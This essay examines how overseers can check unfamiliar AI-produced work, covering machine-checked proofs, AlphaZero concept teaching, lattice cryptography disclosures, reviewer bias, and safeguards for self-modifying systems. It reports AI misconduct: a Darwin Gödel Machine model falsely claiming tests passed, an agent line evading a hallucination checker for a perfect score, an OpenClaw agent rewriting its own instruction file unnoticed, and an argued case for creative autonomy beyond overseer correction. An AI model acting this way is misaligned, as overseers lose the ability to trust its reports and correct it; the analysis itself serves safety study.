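An overseer can check some things about an idea without having the concepts behind it. A laboratory can measure how much weight a new alloy will bear even if nobody knows why it is strong. Finding out why takes further work, and neither the measurement nor the explanation shows whether the alloy will poison a river when it corrodes. Overseers therefore have to check separately whether an artifact is correct, meaning that it does what its producer claims, whether people understand it, and whether its consequences are acceptable.

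### What a proof checker can settle

Yang–Mills theory describes fields such as the one that holds quarks together inside a proton. Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote it down in 1954 (*Yang-Mills Exists*, on the physics blog 4gravitons, 2026). Physicists use the quantum version constantly, but for decades nobody could prove that their calculations described a consistent mathematical object. Jaffe and Witten's *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory* sets out the problem for the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof that the theory exists and has a "mass gap", a minimum mass for its particles. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced an AI proof that the theory exists, but the proof does not establish the mass gap.

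The proof came as a manuscript and a formal version for Lean. *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) gives the manuscript's length as 1,147 pages. Lean accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed logical rules, and it verified that the final theorem follows from the definitions. That guarantee holds even if nobody recognizes any of the ideas in the proof.

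However, Lean cannot check whether the definitions match what people mean by the words. Suppose a programmer claims to have written a program that sorts lists, and proves in Lean that its output is always in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies this theorem, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The proof is valid, but the theorem is too weak to support the claim. The programmer also has to prove that the output contains exactly the same items as the input.

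OpenAI asked outside experts to organize the review, and five physicists formed a committee. The Nobel laureate David Gross chaired it, and its members included Jaffe, who had helped write the problem description. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statement were standard, and whether the formal proof matched the informal one. On November 25, Douglas and colleagues reported a gap much like the one in the sorting example. The formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

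A theorem about quantum fields could be too weak if it stated only that some theory satisfies a standard list of axioms for quantum field theories. Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization of QFT*, proved in Lean that a free quantum field satisfies these axioms. Particles in a free field never interact, so it is far simpler than Yang–Mills theory, yet it would be enough to make the theorem true.

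The committee members could close this gap because they knew what Yang–Mills theory was supposed to be. They did not need to foresee how anyone would construct it. Overseers can therefore use a proof checker to verify an unfamiliar answer, as long as someone is familiar with the question.

The committee also found that the submission did not properly credit the earlier human work behind its construction. Lean cannot detect this fault, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on who had the idea. But a novelty reward has to account for it, because a system that leaves out its sources makes its artifacts look newer than they are, and a judge who relies on the system's own account will reward them too highly. Missing credit also makes it harder for overseers to find the people best placed to explain the ideas.

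Machine checking can also expose a mistake in an idea that experts do understand. In summer 2026, Daniel Simon claimed in *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) to have found a fast quantum method that would have broken much of lattice cryptography, a leading family of codes meant to withstand quantum computers. The claim deserved attention because Simon had invented one of the best-known quantum algorithms. Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry followed the argument closely enough to find a limit on what the method could do, and wrote a computer-checked proof of it. According to a summary by the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein (2026) on August 15, they showed that the method's number of steps divided by its chance of success is at least 2^(n/9), where n measures the size of the problem. When n is 900, that is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰ steps. A method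 whose number of steps grew as n³, which would count as fast, would take 729 million. Simon posted a revised version in October, but the three researchers have not withdrawn their result, according to *Quantum Security & PQC* (2026).

### Learning chess ideas from AlphaZero

People can confirm that a proof is correct long before they understand it. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) dates the mathematician Levent Alpöge's announcement of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, to November 20, 2026. By the next day, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematics library had declared full confidence in the AI-assisted proof. News Made Clear's *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician’s Riemann hypothesis proof* (2026) describes explaining the argument as a separate challenge.

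That challenge is growing quickly. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's AI manuscripts "raw research data" that scientists still have to turn into understanding. OpenAI's mathematics repository listed 719 manuscripts in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation have committed $15 million in funding and resources for human review of such work.

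Chess offers some direct evidence about whether people can learn ideas that an AI found without them. AlphaZero became stronger than any human by playing against itself, without ever seeing a human game. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero's neural network and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

The researchers looked for concepts by comparing the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. For each position, the network computes a long list of internal numbers, 16,384 in the layer they mainly used. Suppose there were only two. After the first and second moves of the preferred line they are (3, 1) and (4, 2), and in a rejected line they are (1, 4) and (2, 5). The first number is higher in the preferred line at both steps, so it may represent something AlphaZero selected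 moves to increase. The researchers used optimization to find the simplest weighted combination of internal numbers that separated the lines in this way, and treated each combination they found as a candidate concept.

Many candidates were familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them:

1. They used only positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, which favoured concepts that the program had learned late in training.
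2. They tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not know it, and kept the concept if this student then did better on new positions. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
3. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce it better than patterns from human games could. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

Fewer than 20 out of every 1,000 candidates would survive the second and third steps.

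The grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all among the strongest players in the world. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines, with no explanation in words. Finally they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues give the scores as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

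| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

For one concept, AlphaZero's plans included giving up the queen for a knight and a bishop, and advancing a pawn that sheltered its own king. Both go against what chess teachers recommend. The grandmaster who studied this concept matched none of AlphaZero's moves in the first four puzzles and two in the last four, and called the pawn advance "not natural".

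All four players improved, but the evidence is weak. The fourth grandmaster solved only one more puzzle than before, and the later puzzles may have been easier, since they were different from the first set. The study also describes no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other AlphaZero positions, though the researchers did make that comparison with the student network. Without such a group, we can't tell whether the players learned the concepts or only a general sense of what AlphaZero tends to play. One player found the right move for a concept before studying it but chose a different move from AlphaZero's afterwards. The wording is more cautious in the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), which uses "suggest" instead of "show" to describe the improvement.

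The grandmasters also already knew most of the concepts they needed, and the rules of chess stayed the same. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had found that many human chess concepts can be read from the network, even though nobody taught them to it. Schut and colleagues think that the new concepts often combine familiar ones, such as space and piece activity, in ways that break the usual principles. The experiment therefore supports the claim that ideas close to what experts already know are learnable, in Hughes and colleagues' sense. It is weak evidence about ideas with no human counterpart, particularly since the researchers had discarded any concept that the student network failed to learn.

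Even after studying, these players chose a different move from AlphaZero's in more than half of the puzzles. If an overseer approved only moves that a grandmaster would have chosen, they would reject many excellent ones. This matters little in a game, because anyone can see who wins.

### When a correct result is dangerous

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography that unreleased Claude models had found. A lattice is a regular grid of points. In hundreds of dimensions, finding the shortest distance between two points of the grid is extremely hard, and cryptographers base codes on problems like this. Some use structured lattices, whose repeating patterns make the codes more efficient but may also help an attacker.

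The main result was a quantum attack on some structured-lattice problems. Lean had checked the proofs, so the mathematics was not in doubt. But people who use codes based on these problems needed to know whether their data was safe, and they could not tell from the theorem alone, because it describes how the resources an attack needs grow with the size of the problem, while a bank or hospital uses a code of one particular size.

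An invented example shows how different these can be. Suppose the best old attack on a problem of size n takes 2^(n/4) steps, while a new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³).

| Size n | Old attack | New attack | Cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2²⁵⁶ steps | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps | Old |
| 16,384 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps | 2²⁷⁴⁴ steps | New |
| 1,048,576 | 2²⁶²¹⁴⁴ steps | 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ steps | New |

The new attack is a major theoretical advance because the computation it needs grows far more slowly as the code gets larger. It doesn't yet affect anyone using a code of size 1,024, because at that size it is much worse than an earlier attack that was already infeasible.

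The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, found the real situation to be similar. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks against ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the main US standards for these codes. The panel expects the attack to improve but does not know whether the improvements will ever threaten the standards. On December 3, the US standards agency NIST said in *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* that it had assessed the findings and remained confident in its standards.

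Someone who understood the theorem perfectly could still draw a harmful conclusion from it, such as that organizations should stop adopting lattice codes because a new attack weakens them in theory. CIRG recommends that they keep switching, because a much smaller quantum computer could break the older codes that most systems still use. It also advises them to choose the highest security level their systems can handle, combine codes based on different mathematics, and build systems in which a broken code can be replaced quickly. It wants standards bodies to approve more varied codes, even if they are less efficient. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and other companies joined the US National Security Agency in urging a fast switch. This advice depends on facts about computers, costs and habits that are not in the proof.

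People also had to decide when to share the results and with whom. Anthropic gave the results to several members of the panel on November 16, two weeks before publication. It had taken similar care in the summer, after one of its researchers used the model Mythos Preview to find a faster attack on HAWK, a proposed method of signing digital documents. Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* says the company told HAWK's designers in June, gave advance copies to the US government and industry, and notified NIST's public mailing list when it published.

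The Yang–Mills committee faced a milder version of the same decision. Mathematicians objected when it held back the proof during the review. Douglas and colleagues still think a short delay is valuable, because readers then get the result together with an account of what it establishes. But they concluded that a group should not set the policy it applies, and on November 25 they released the rest of OpenAI's material, marked as unassessed. A proof checker would treat a physics proof and a practical attack on a code the same way, but releasing a flawed physics proof early mostly wastes readers' time, while releasing the attack early could expose people's private data.

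### How reviewers score unfamiliar work

When no program can check the work, overseers usually ask experts to score it. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016) tested how experts respond to novelty in a real competition for medical research grants. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues randomly assigned 150 proposals to 142 researchers, who scored 15 each, giving 2,130 scores. They measured a proposal's novelty by how many pairs of its standard medical keywords had never appeared together in earlier publications.

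The researchers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They also scored proposals close to their own specialty lower, perhaps because they could see more of the flaws. So an overseer cannot fix the problem just by finding a reviewer who works closer to the subject. The experiment is limited because the researchers scored the proposals before anyone did the research, and some of the novel ones may have deserved their low marks.

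In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) studied papers published in 2001. They counted a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to unlikely combinations. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the most cited 1% in the long run, but not in the first few years. They also appeared in less prestigious journals than their later influence would suggest, and much of the recognition came from other fields. Their citation counts also varied more, so novelty was risky and did not guarantee importance. Citations measure how much attention a paper gets, and correct papers can be overlooked.

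Both studies measured recombination, as new pairs of known keywords or known journals. Reviewers in the grant experiment had names for all the parts and still gave the new combinations lower scores. They would probably be harsher on an idea whose parts they had no names for, although neither study tested this.

These habits would distort a reward based on expert ratings. A system trained on scores collected within a year or two would learn that moderately new work earns the highest reward, as it would under formulas that peak at a fixed level of novelty. Wary reviewers would reject more ideas, but this is not a reliable safeguard, because a reviewer who gives low marks to everything strange has no special ability to pick out the strange things that are harmful. Such a reviewer would turn down Lobachevsky's geometry, yet might approve combining ceftriaxone with lansoprazole because both drugs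 are familiar. Asking for separate verdicts on correctness, understanding and consequences would help a little, because reviewers would then have to name a fault instead of lowering an overall score.

### Fields where unfamiliar ideas can be checked

People can check an unfamiliar idea if they can state in advance, using concepts they already have, what would count as success. The Unique Games proof met this condition because it used a strange code to prove a conjecture that theorists had stated in 2002. People can do this much more often in some fields than in others.

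| Field | Check that needs no familiarity with the idea | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A machine-checked proof | Whether the theorem is the intended one, and whether it matters |
| Software with a complete formal specification | A proof that the program meets the specification | Whether the specification leaves out something important |
| Board games | Results against strong opponents | Very little |
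| Code-breaking | Running the attack and recovering the secret | Whom to tell, and what to replace |
| Medicine | A controlled trial that counts outcomes such as deaths | Which outcomes to count, and for how long |
| Research proposals, art and philosophy | None | Almost everything |

The simplest way to check an attack on a code is to run it. Nobody can run Anthropic's lattice attack, because it needs an enormous quantum computer, so cryptographers had to rely on a proof. A claim that a code is secure is even harder to check, because a successful attack would disprove it but years without a published attack don't prove it.

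A clinical trial can test a drug without any theory of how the drug works, but it is slow and detects only the harms that someone decides to count. A six-month trial of X-rays would have missed the cancers they caused years later.

In each field with a check, the new idea answers an old question. Some transformations introduce a new question, and the check is then much less useful. For example, no theorem that Bolyai and Lobachevsky proved could settle whether a geometry with many parallels was worth having. A designer can therefore reward alien methods fairly safely when the goal is fixed, a program can check whether it has been met, and the result can do little harm. If the system also proposes its own goals, there is no longer a fixed goal to check its methods against.

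## What if the system changes its own standard of success?

In Wiggins's account of transformation, a system changes the rules that define its space or direct its search but keeps its evaluation rules, so an overseer can still ask whether the results are better. If the evaluation rules change too, the system is no longer searching for what the overseer asked for.

### One design system, three changes

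Suppose a program designs open-topped boxes with square bases from a 10 cm by 10 cm sheet of card, and its overseer wants the box that holds the most. Under the space rules, the program must cut a square from each corner and fold up the sides, and the base must be at least 1 cm wide. Under the search rules, it tries only squares a whole number of centimetres wide. Cutting squares x cm wide gives a volume of x(10 − 2x)² cm³, and the best result is 72 cm³, when x is 2.

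The program then makes three changes, each on top of the last:

1. It changes its search rules and tries tenths of a centimetre.
2. It changes its space rules and allows itself to cut the card anywhere and glue the pieces together. A base of width s then leaves 100 − s² of card for the walls, which gives a volume of s(100 − s²)/4.
3. It changes its evaluation rules and looks for the tallest box.

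| Rules | Width of base | Height | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 cm | 2 cm | 72 cm³ |
| New search rules | 6.6 cm | 1.7 cm | 74.1 cm³ |
| New space rules | 5.8 cm | 2.9 cm | 96.2 cm³ |
| New evaluation rules | 1 cm | 24.75 cm | 24.75 cm³ |

After the first two changes the box holds more, and an overseer who had never thought of gluing could confirm this by filling it with rice. After the third change, the volume falls by about three quarters, but the program's own score, which is now the height, rises from 2.9 to 24.75. On a chart of that score, this would look like the biggest improvement so far. The earlier progress also makes the result worse, because without glue the box could be at most 4.5 cm high.

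Reward hacking could produce the same tube if the program still scored boxes by volume but used a faulty sensor that overstated the volume of tall ones. Repairing the sensor would make that program return to the 96.2 cm³ box, but it wouldn't affect a program that scores boxes by height.

A new standard can also be hard to reverse. If the program judges proposed changes to its rules by its current standard, height, it will reject a return to volume because that would cut the height from 24.75 cm to 2.9 cm. But by the same logic, it would have rejected the original switch from volume to height. Something else has to cause that switch, such as a random edit, an outside influence, or a novelty reward for new standards as well as new boxes. An ordinary novelty reward does not change its own standard in this way. Novelty search gives an artifact a smaller reward once the archive contains similar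 ones, but the formula stays the same.

Sometimes the new standard is better. Suppose the overseer needed a box for a 20 cm paintbrush but carelessly asked for volume. The tube would be the only box in the table tall enough. The program's rules don't distinguish this case from the bad one, because the two differ in what the overseer needs.

### Why some researchers want this

Many researchers in computational creativity, which studies whether software itself can be creative, would consider a program that revised its own standards an achievement. Interalia Magazine's *From Computational Creativity to Creative AI and Back Again* contrasts them with the Creative AI movement, whose members build tools for people to use and tend to reject the idea that software should be independently creative.

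Jennings (2008), in *Developing Creativity*, starts from the complaint that creative software is only an elaborate tool for expressing its programmer's creativity. Jennings thinks that greater creativity lies in choosing which problems to solve, so a program has to be seen to pursue a vision it chose independently. This requires what Jennings calls creative autonomy, which has three conditions:

- The program can judge a work without consulting anyone at the time.
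- It starts and guides changes to its standards without anyone telling it when or how.
- Neither its judgements nor its changes are purely random.

Jennings sketches how a program might meet these conditions. The program begins with no preferences of its own, learns what various critics like, and gives more weight to the critics it favours. In a simple version with two critics, it weights Ada's opinion at 60% and Ben's at 40%. They rate one of its posters 9 and 4 out of 10, so its own rating is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 4 = 7, and it stores the poster in a memory of past successes. Later Ada's taste changes and her rating drops to 3, which would cut the program's rating to 3.4. But Jennings's program has to keep rating its past successes highly, as a proud artist might. If its rating can't fall below 6, it must add a preference of its own worth 2.6 points, perhaps for the colour blue, which then affects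 how it judges other posters.

Another of Jennings's routes begins when someone asks the program to explain a judgement. The program gives a simple rule that doesn't match how it reached the judgement, then adopts the rule. Psychologists have found that people do much the same. An overseer would probably see both routes as faults, since in one the program adjusts its standards to protect its rating of its own work, and in the other it adopts a rule it made up to explain itself.

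Jennings's definition of autonomy itself, not just these mechanisms, conflicts with oversight. Jennings argues that a program with only one critic would not be autonomous, because the critic could keep provoking changes until the program had the standards the critic wanted. With many critics, no single one could easily steer it. An overseer would therefore lose the ability to correct a system that is autonomous in Jennings's sense. Jennings also rules out a program that relies on someone else to tell it when its new standards are acceptable, so needing an overseer's approval for each new standard would disqualify it.

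The case for creative autonomy is mainly about who deserves the credit. Jennings does not claim that an autonomous program would produce better work, and says the design still has to be demonstrated empirically. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* distinguishes functionalist creativity, which depends on whether the output is new, valuable and surprising, from ontological creativity, which depends on the process behind the output and its personal and social sides. A laboratory that wants new proofs or materials needs only functionalist creativity, so it has little reason to give up control over the standard of success. The case for autonomy is stronger in art, where an artist's taste is part of what people value and a bad choice does little harm.

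### What the designer wants, what the search rewards and what the agents pursue

A system's standard of success can also shift without anyone editing a rule. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three levels of incentive and illustrate them by imagining that biological evolution aimed to produce beneficial intelligence.

| Level | Meaning | In human evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective | What the designer wants, including the absence of harm | Beneficial general intelligence |
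| Explicit incentives | What the search actually rewards | Surviving and reproducing |
| Agent incentives | What the resulting agents pursue | Food, sex and eventually many other things |

Ordinary reward hacking comes from a gap between the first two levels, when the search rewards something other than what the designer wanted. The gap between the second and third levels arises because agents pursue stand-ins for the reward. Hunger, for example, helped our ancestors survive, but in rich countries obesity and drug addiction now kill more people than starvation.

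The box program changed its explicit incentives, so an overseer could find the change by reading its scoring formula. But an agent that learns can acquire different aims while the designer's formula stays the same, and an overseer who inspected only the formula would miss the change.

Ecoffet and colleagues think open-ended search also makes the first gap harder to control. In ordinary machine learning, the reward is usually a direct translation of the goal, so a program meant to recognize cats is rewarded for recognizing cats. In open-ended search, the reward is often a guess about which pressures will eventually produce something good. Evolution, for example, rewarded survival for billions of years and eventually produced human intelligence without rewarding intelligence directly. This makes the designer's job more like regulating an economy than designing a product.

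### Should agents outgrow their incentives?

Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that the gap between what a search rewards and what its agents pursue may sometimes be desirable. Reason evolved because it helped people survive and reproduce, but people then used it to ask where their desires came from and whether to follow them. They invented birth control and built institutions that serve purposes other than reproduction. On this view, almost everything of moral worth exists because people moved beyond the incentive that produced them. A society that ruthlessly maximized reproduction would eliminate love, justice and most intellectual life as inefficient.

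AI safety researchers often use the example of a superintelligent machine that turns the planet into paperclips because someone gave it the goal of making them. It might understand that the goal is trivial and carry on anyway. If it could outgrow its goal as people outgrew theirs, it might stop. This is a serious argument for letting a system change its goal, because designers are unlikely ever to write a perfect reward, and an agent that can question a flawed one has at least some chance of doing better.

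The main objection is that nothing ensures the new standard will be a good one. According to the orthogonality thesis, which Ecoffet and colleagues raise and consider fairly well supported, almost any level of ability can go with almost any goal. An agent rewarded for designing vaccines could drop that goal and start making paperclips instead. Sheth and colleagues draw a warning from evolution, which selected for reproductive success but produced creatures that pursue sugar.

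The human example is also less reassuring from the designer's position. People approve of how human values turned out, but they are judging with those same values. A designer who had wanted as many descendants as possible would regard birth control as a failure. Ecoffet and colleagues avoid this problem by supposing that the designer wanted beneficial intelligence, but the people who call the result beneficial were produced by the process they are judging. With AI, people would be in the designer's position, and the agents might approve of their own values even if people found them appalling.

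If there are objective moral truths, a capable agent that changes its own standard of success might reason its way to the same ones that people accept. Ecoffet and colleagues leave open whether such truths exist. Even if they do, an agent could recognize one without caring about it.

They also suggest experiments in which researchers run an open-ended search for a while, copy it, and continue the copies with different random choices to see how far the results diverge. If the agents in most copies ended up cooperative, that would be some evidence that their direction was predictable. Human evolution can't provide this kind of evidence because it is a single run.

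Ecoffet and colleagues point out that breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, so people can sometimes reshape what an open-ended process has made. But the foxes became tame because breeders kept choosing the parents, so the example supports continued control. People had much less control over the cane toads they released in Australia, which damaged ecosystems and didn't solve the problem they were brought in for.

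### Systems that rewrite themselves

AI agents that rewrite their own code provide some evidence about whether standards change in practice. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built one of the best-known examples. Its name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead. It keeps an archive of coding agents, starting with one, and repeats these steps:

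1. Choose a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring.
2. Have the parent study records of its own test results, propose an improvement and write it into a copy of its code.
3. Test the new agent on programming tasks, and add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a test that uses problems from real software projects. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Two of the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded those two.

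These agents could change their tools and working methods, which are search rules, but not the process that chose parents and maintained the archive. Zhang and colleagues kept that process fixed because of a limited computing budget, and they propose letting future agents edit it. Because the process determines which agents get copied, it is the explicit incentive, and an agent that could edit it might change the standard of success for all its descendants.

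In a further experiment, one line of agents gamed the scoring. The language model behind the agents sometimes falsely wrote that it had run a test and that the test had passed. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this, and wrote a checker that looked for imitations of the records left by real tool use. One line of agents made real progress and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two modifications, without solving the problem. Its code no longer left the records in the form the checker relied on, despite instructions not to change them, so the checker had nothing to detect.

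This agent gamed its standard of success without changing it. The scoring formula was the same before and after, and the agent's success depended on it. If the researchers had repaired the checker, the agent would have lost its advantage, like the box program with the faulty sensor. It isn't clear that the agent was trying to cheat. A comment in the new code describes the change as a switch to a more structured format, and an innocent change of format would have earned the same perfect score. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checker from the agents while the agents rewrote themselves, and found that gaming was more frequent when they didn't hide it.

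Some other systems can change more of themselves. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can also modify their procedure for making modifications. They are still changing only their search rules as long as they cannot change the test of success. The standard did change in the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which followed the Darwin Gödel Machine, but its designers made the change. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), they guide the search with a measure of all of an agent's descendants, so an agent with a mediocre score can still count as promising.

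### The agent that edited its own instructions

A reported case involving OpenClaw, the agent software from the email incident, comes closer to a changed standard. Sheth and colleagues write that an agent set up a nightly task that added new instructions to its own SOUL.md, a file that guides its behaviour, and that people noticed the resulting drift only two weeks later. The evidence is thin, because they are repeating a 2026 post by CrewClaw about setting permissions for OpenClaw agents and don't describe what the agent wrote.

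The mechanism is at least plausible. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that the agent can edit its plain-text instruction files, and that the software puts one of them, SOUL.md, in front of the language model before it starts work. An edit made one night can therefore shape everything the agent does the next day. In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, a user describes such edits as ordinary behaviour. The agent updated all seven of its instruction files on its own, and in one the user found a "strategic decision filter" that they had never dictated but thought fitted well. Sheth and colleagues add that people can install "Self-Evolve" extensions, which let an agent change its configuration, prompts and memory without asking for confirmation.

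Editing the file doesn't prove that the standard changed, because the file can hold several kinds of rule. "Check the calendar before replying" would change how the agent searches for a good answer, while "Finishing quickly matters more than asking permission" would change what counts as one. The report mentions no score that the agent could have been gaming, so a changed standard is a more natural reading here than for the Darwin Gödel Machine. But we can't tell whether that reading is right without the words the agent added, which the report doesn't include.

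## Which safeguards have been proposed, and what novelty do they cost?

If the OpenClaw user had made SOUL.md read-only, the agent couldn't have added instructions to it. A read-only file protects the standard of success but doesn't limit what a system does to meet it. The survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) sorts safeguards for self-changing systems into three groups. Some restrict the changes a system may try, some screen the changes it keeps, and some improve defences by testing them against attackers that also improve. All three can block good ideas along with bad ones.

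### Staying close to known safe behaviour

Sheth and colleagues suggest letting a system explore only within a set distance of behaviour that people know is safe. The effect of this limit depends heavily on where the distance is measured from. For example, a system that designs machines might have to keep each new design within 0.1 of an approved one.

If every accepted design counts as approved, fifty steps of 0.1 in the same direction end 5.0 away from the original, fifty times the limit, although no step broke the rule. If the system always measures distance from the original design, it can't drift, but it soon runs out of new designs. With a single feature, and a rule that designs must differ by at least 0.02 to count as new, only 11 designs fit between −0.1 and 0.1. More features or a higher limit would leave more room, but the number of designs would still be finite, so the system would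 stop being open-ended.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) proposes an algorithm that starts from a known safe set and enlarges it only as measurements allow. The algorithm also avoids places from which it could not safely return. It assumes that safety never changes too abruptly. Suppose a machine needs a safety score of at least 1, and the score can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance between designs. If the original design scores 3, every design within (3 − 1)/2 = 1 unit must be safe, so the system can test one at that distance and repeat the calculation.

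| Distance of tested design from the original | Measured safety score | Designs must be safe out to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| 1.75 | 1.6 | 2.05 |
| 2.05 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

The system gets far beyond 0.1 without testing an unsafe design, and its steps shrink as it nears danger. However, it can't cross a dangerous gap. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) points out that methods like this can miss the best option if it lies in a separate safe region. Some transformations require crossing such a gap. For example, a country can drive safely on the left or on the right, but it can't safely switch one car at a time.

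The assumption that safety changes gradually also fails for some recombinations. Adding a nitrate to a prescription for sildenafil changes it by only one drug, but the combination can kill. The limit's effectiveness also depends on the features used to measure distance. In the maze, robot R went through a wall and finished exactly where an earlier robot had, so its distance based on final position would be 0, which is within the limit.

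Developers of language models use a related limit, which penalizes a model for moving too far from the probabilities of an earlier version. If the earlier version would take some action one time in 1,000, the penalty for always taking it is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this limit is unreliable for an advanced agent when the earlier version is a model that has learned to predict a trusted person. In an unfamiliar situation, the predictor can't be sure what the person would do, so it gives some probability to actions the person would never take, and the agent can choose those with little penalty. The limit may therefore be weakest in the most novel situations. Cohen and colleagues thought the systems of 2024 were too weak to fail in exactly this way, but an experiment with a language model gave some evidence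 that the problem could matter in practice.

### A budget for each step

Sheth and colleagues also propose budgets that limit how complex an artifact can be or how much it can differ from the one before, so that overseers can keep up. Small steps can still add up, so a budget needs regular reviews. *Qualixar OS* (2026) describes software for coordinating AI agents that uses both a budget and regular reviews. The reward can rise by at most 0.15 per round, and the system stops for human review after five rounds, which limits the total rise between reviews to 0.75. The system also needs human approval to change the criteria it uses to judge results.

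This budget limits improvement rather than novelty. A radically different design that scores 0.1 higher gets full credit, while a slight variation that scores 0.3 higher gets only half. A length budget of 100 pages would have excluded OpenAI's 1,147-page Yang–Mills manuscript, but it would still allow someone to replace the parallel postulate by changing "exactly one" to "more than one".

A budget aimed at transformation could instead limit how many other rules depend on the one being changed, using the count that Schapiro and colleagues devised. With a limit of two in the earlier astronomy graph, a system could freely revise the claim that the planets revolve around the Earth, but would need approval to move the Earth from the centre. Because the rule with the most dependents is always an axiom, lowering the limit blocks changes to axioms first. A system that drew its own graph could get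 around the limit by merging several rules into one.

### A minimum standard

A designer can also require every artifact to meet a minimum standard before its novelty counts. Charity, Rajesh and colleagues (2020), in *Say "Sul Sul!" to SimSim, A Sims-Inspired Platform for Sandbox Game AI*, measured how much novelty this requirement loses, using a simplified version of the game The Sims. Their program furnished a one-room house where a simulated person had to live for 100 time steps. Each house was scored from 0 to 1 on how well it met the person's six needs, such as hunger and energy, and scored 0 if the person died. Each search tried 100,000 houses, and the table gives averages over 20 runs.

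| Search | Novel houses found | Average score of houses in the population | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty only | 181 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Novelty with a minimum score of 0.1 | 63 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| Novelty with a minimum score of 0.2 | 62 | 0.16 | 0.57 |

The minimum cut the number of novel houses by about two thirds, but the real loss was probably smaller. Houses in the novelty-only search had an average score of 0.03, so most of them probably killed their occupant, and it isn't clear how many of the 181 were livable. Doubling the minimum caused almost no further loss.

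Some designers raise the minimum as the search improves. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) describes a method in which the minimum starts at the lowest possible score, moves towards a chosen percentile of the current population's scores, and never falls. If the designer has chosen the 50th percentile and half the robots score below 0.3, the minimum moves towards 0.3. A minimum that rises too quickly could eliminate useful ancestors. For example, it could have eliminated two ancestors of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent, because both scored lower than their parents.

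A minimum standard can leave room for all three kinds of novelty. *Universe of Thoughts* tries out changed rules while keeping a task's requirements fixed, and it keeps a change only if it preserves the task's core difficulty and opens a meaningfully different set of solutions. But the requirements rule out only the harms that someone thought to list. The score in the Sims experiment didn't require sleep, and in half the final houses a coffee maker had replaced the bed because it restored more energy and also relieved hunger.

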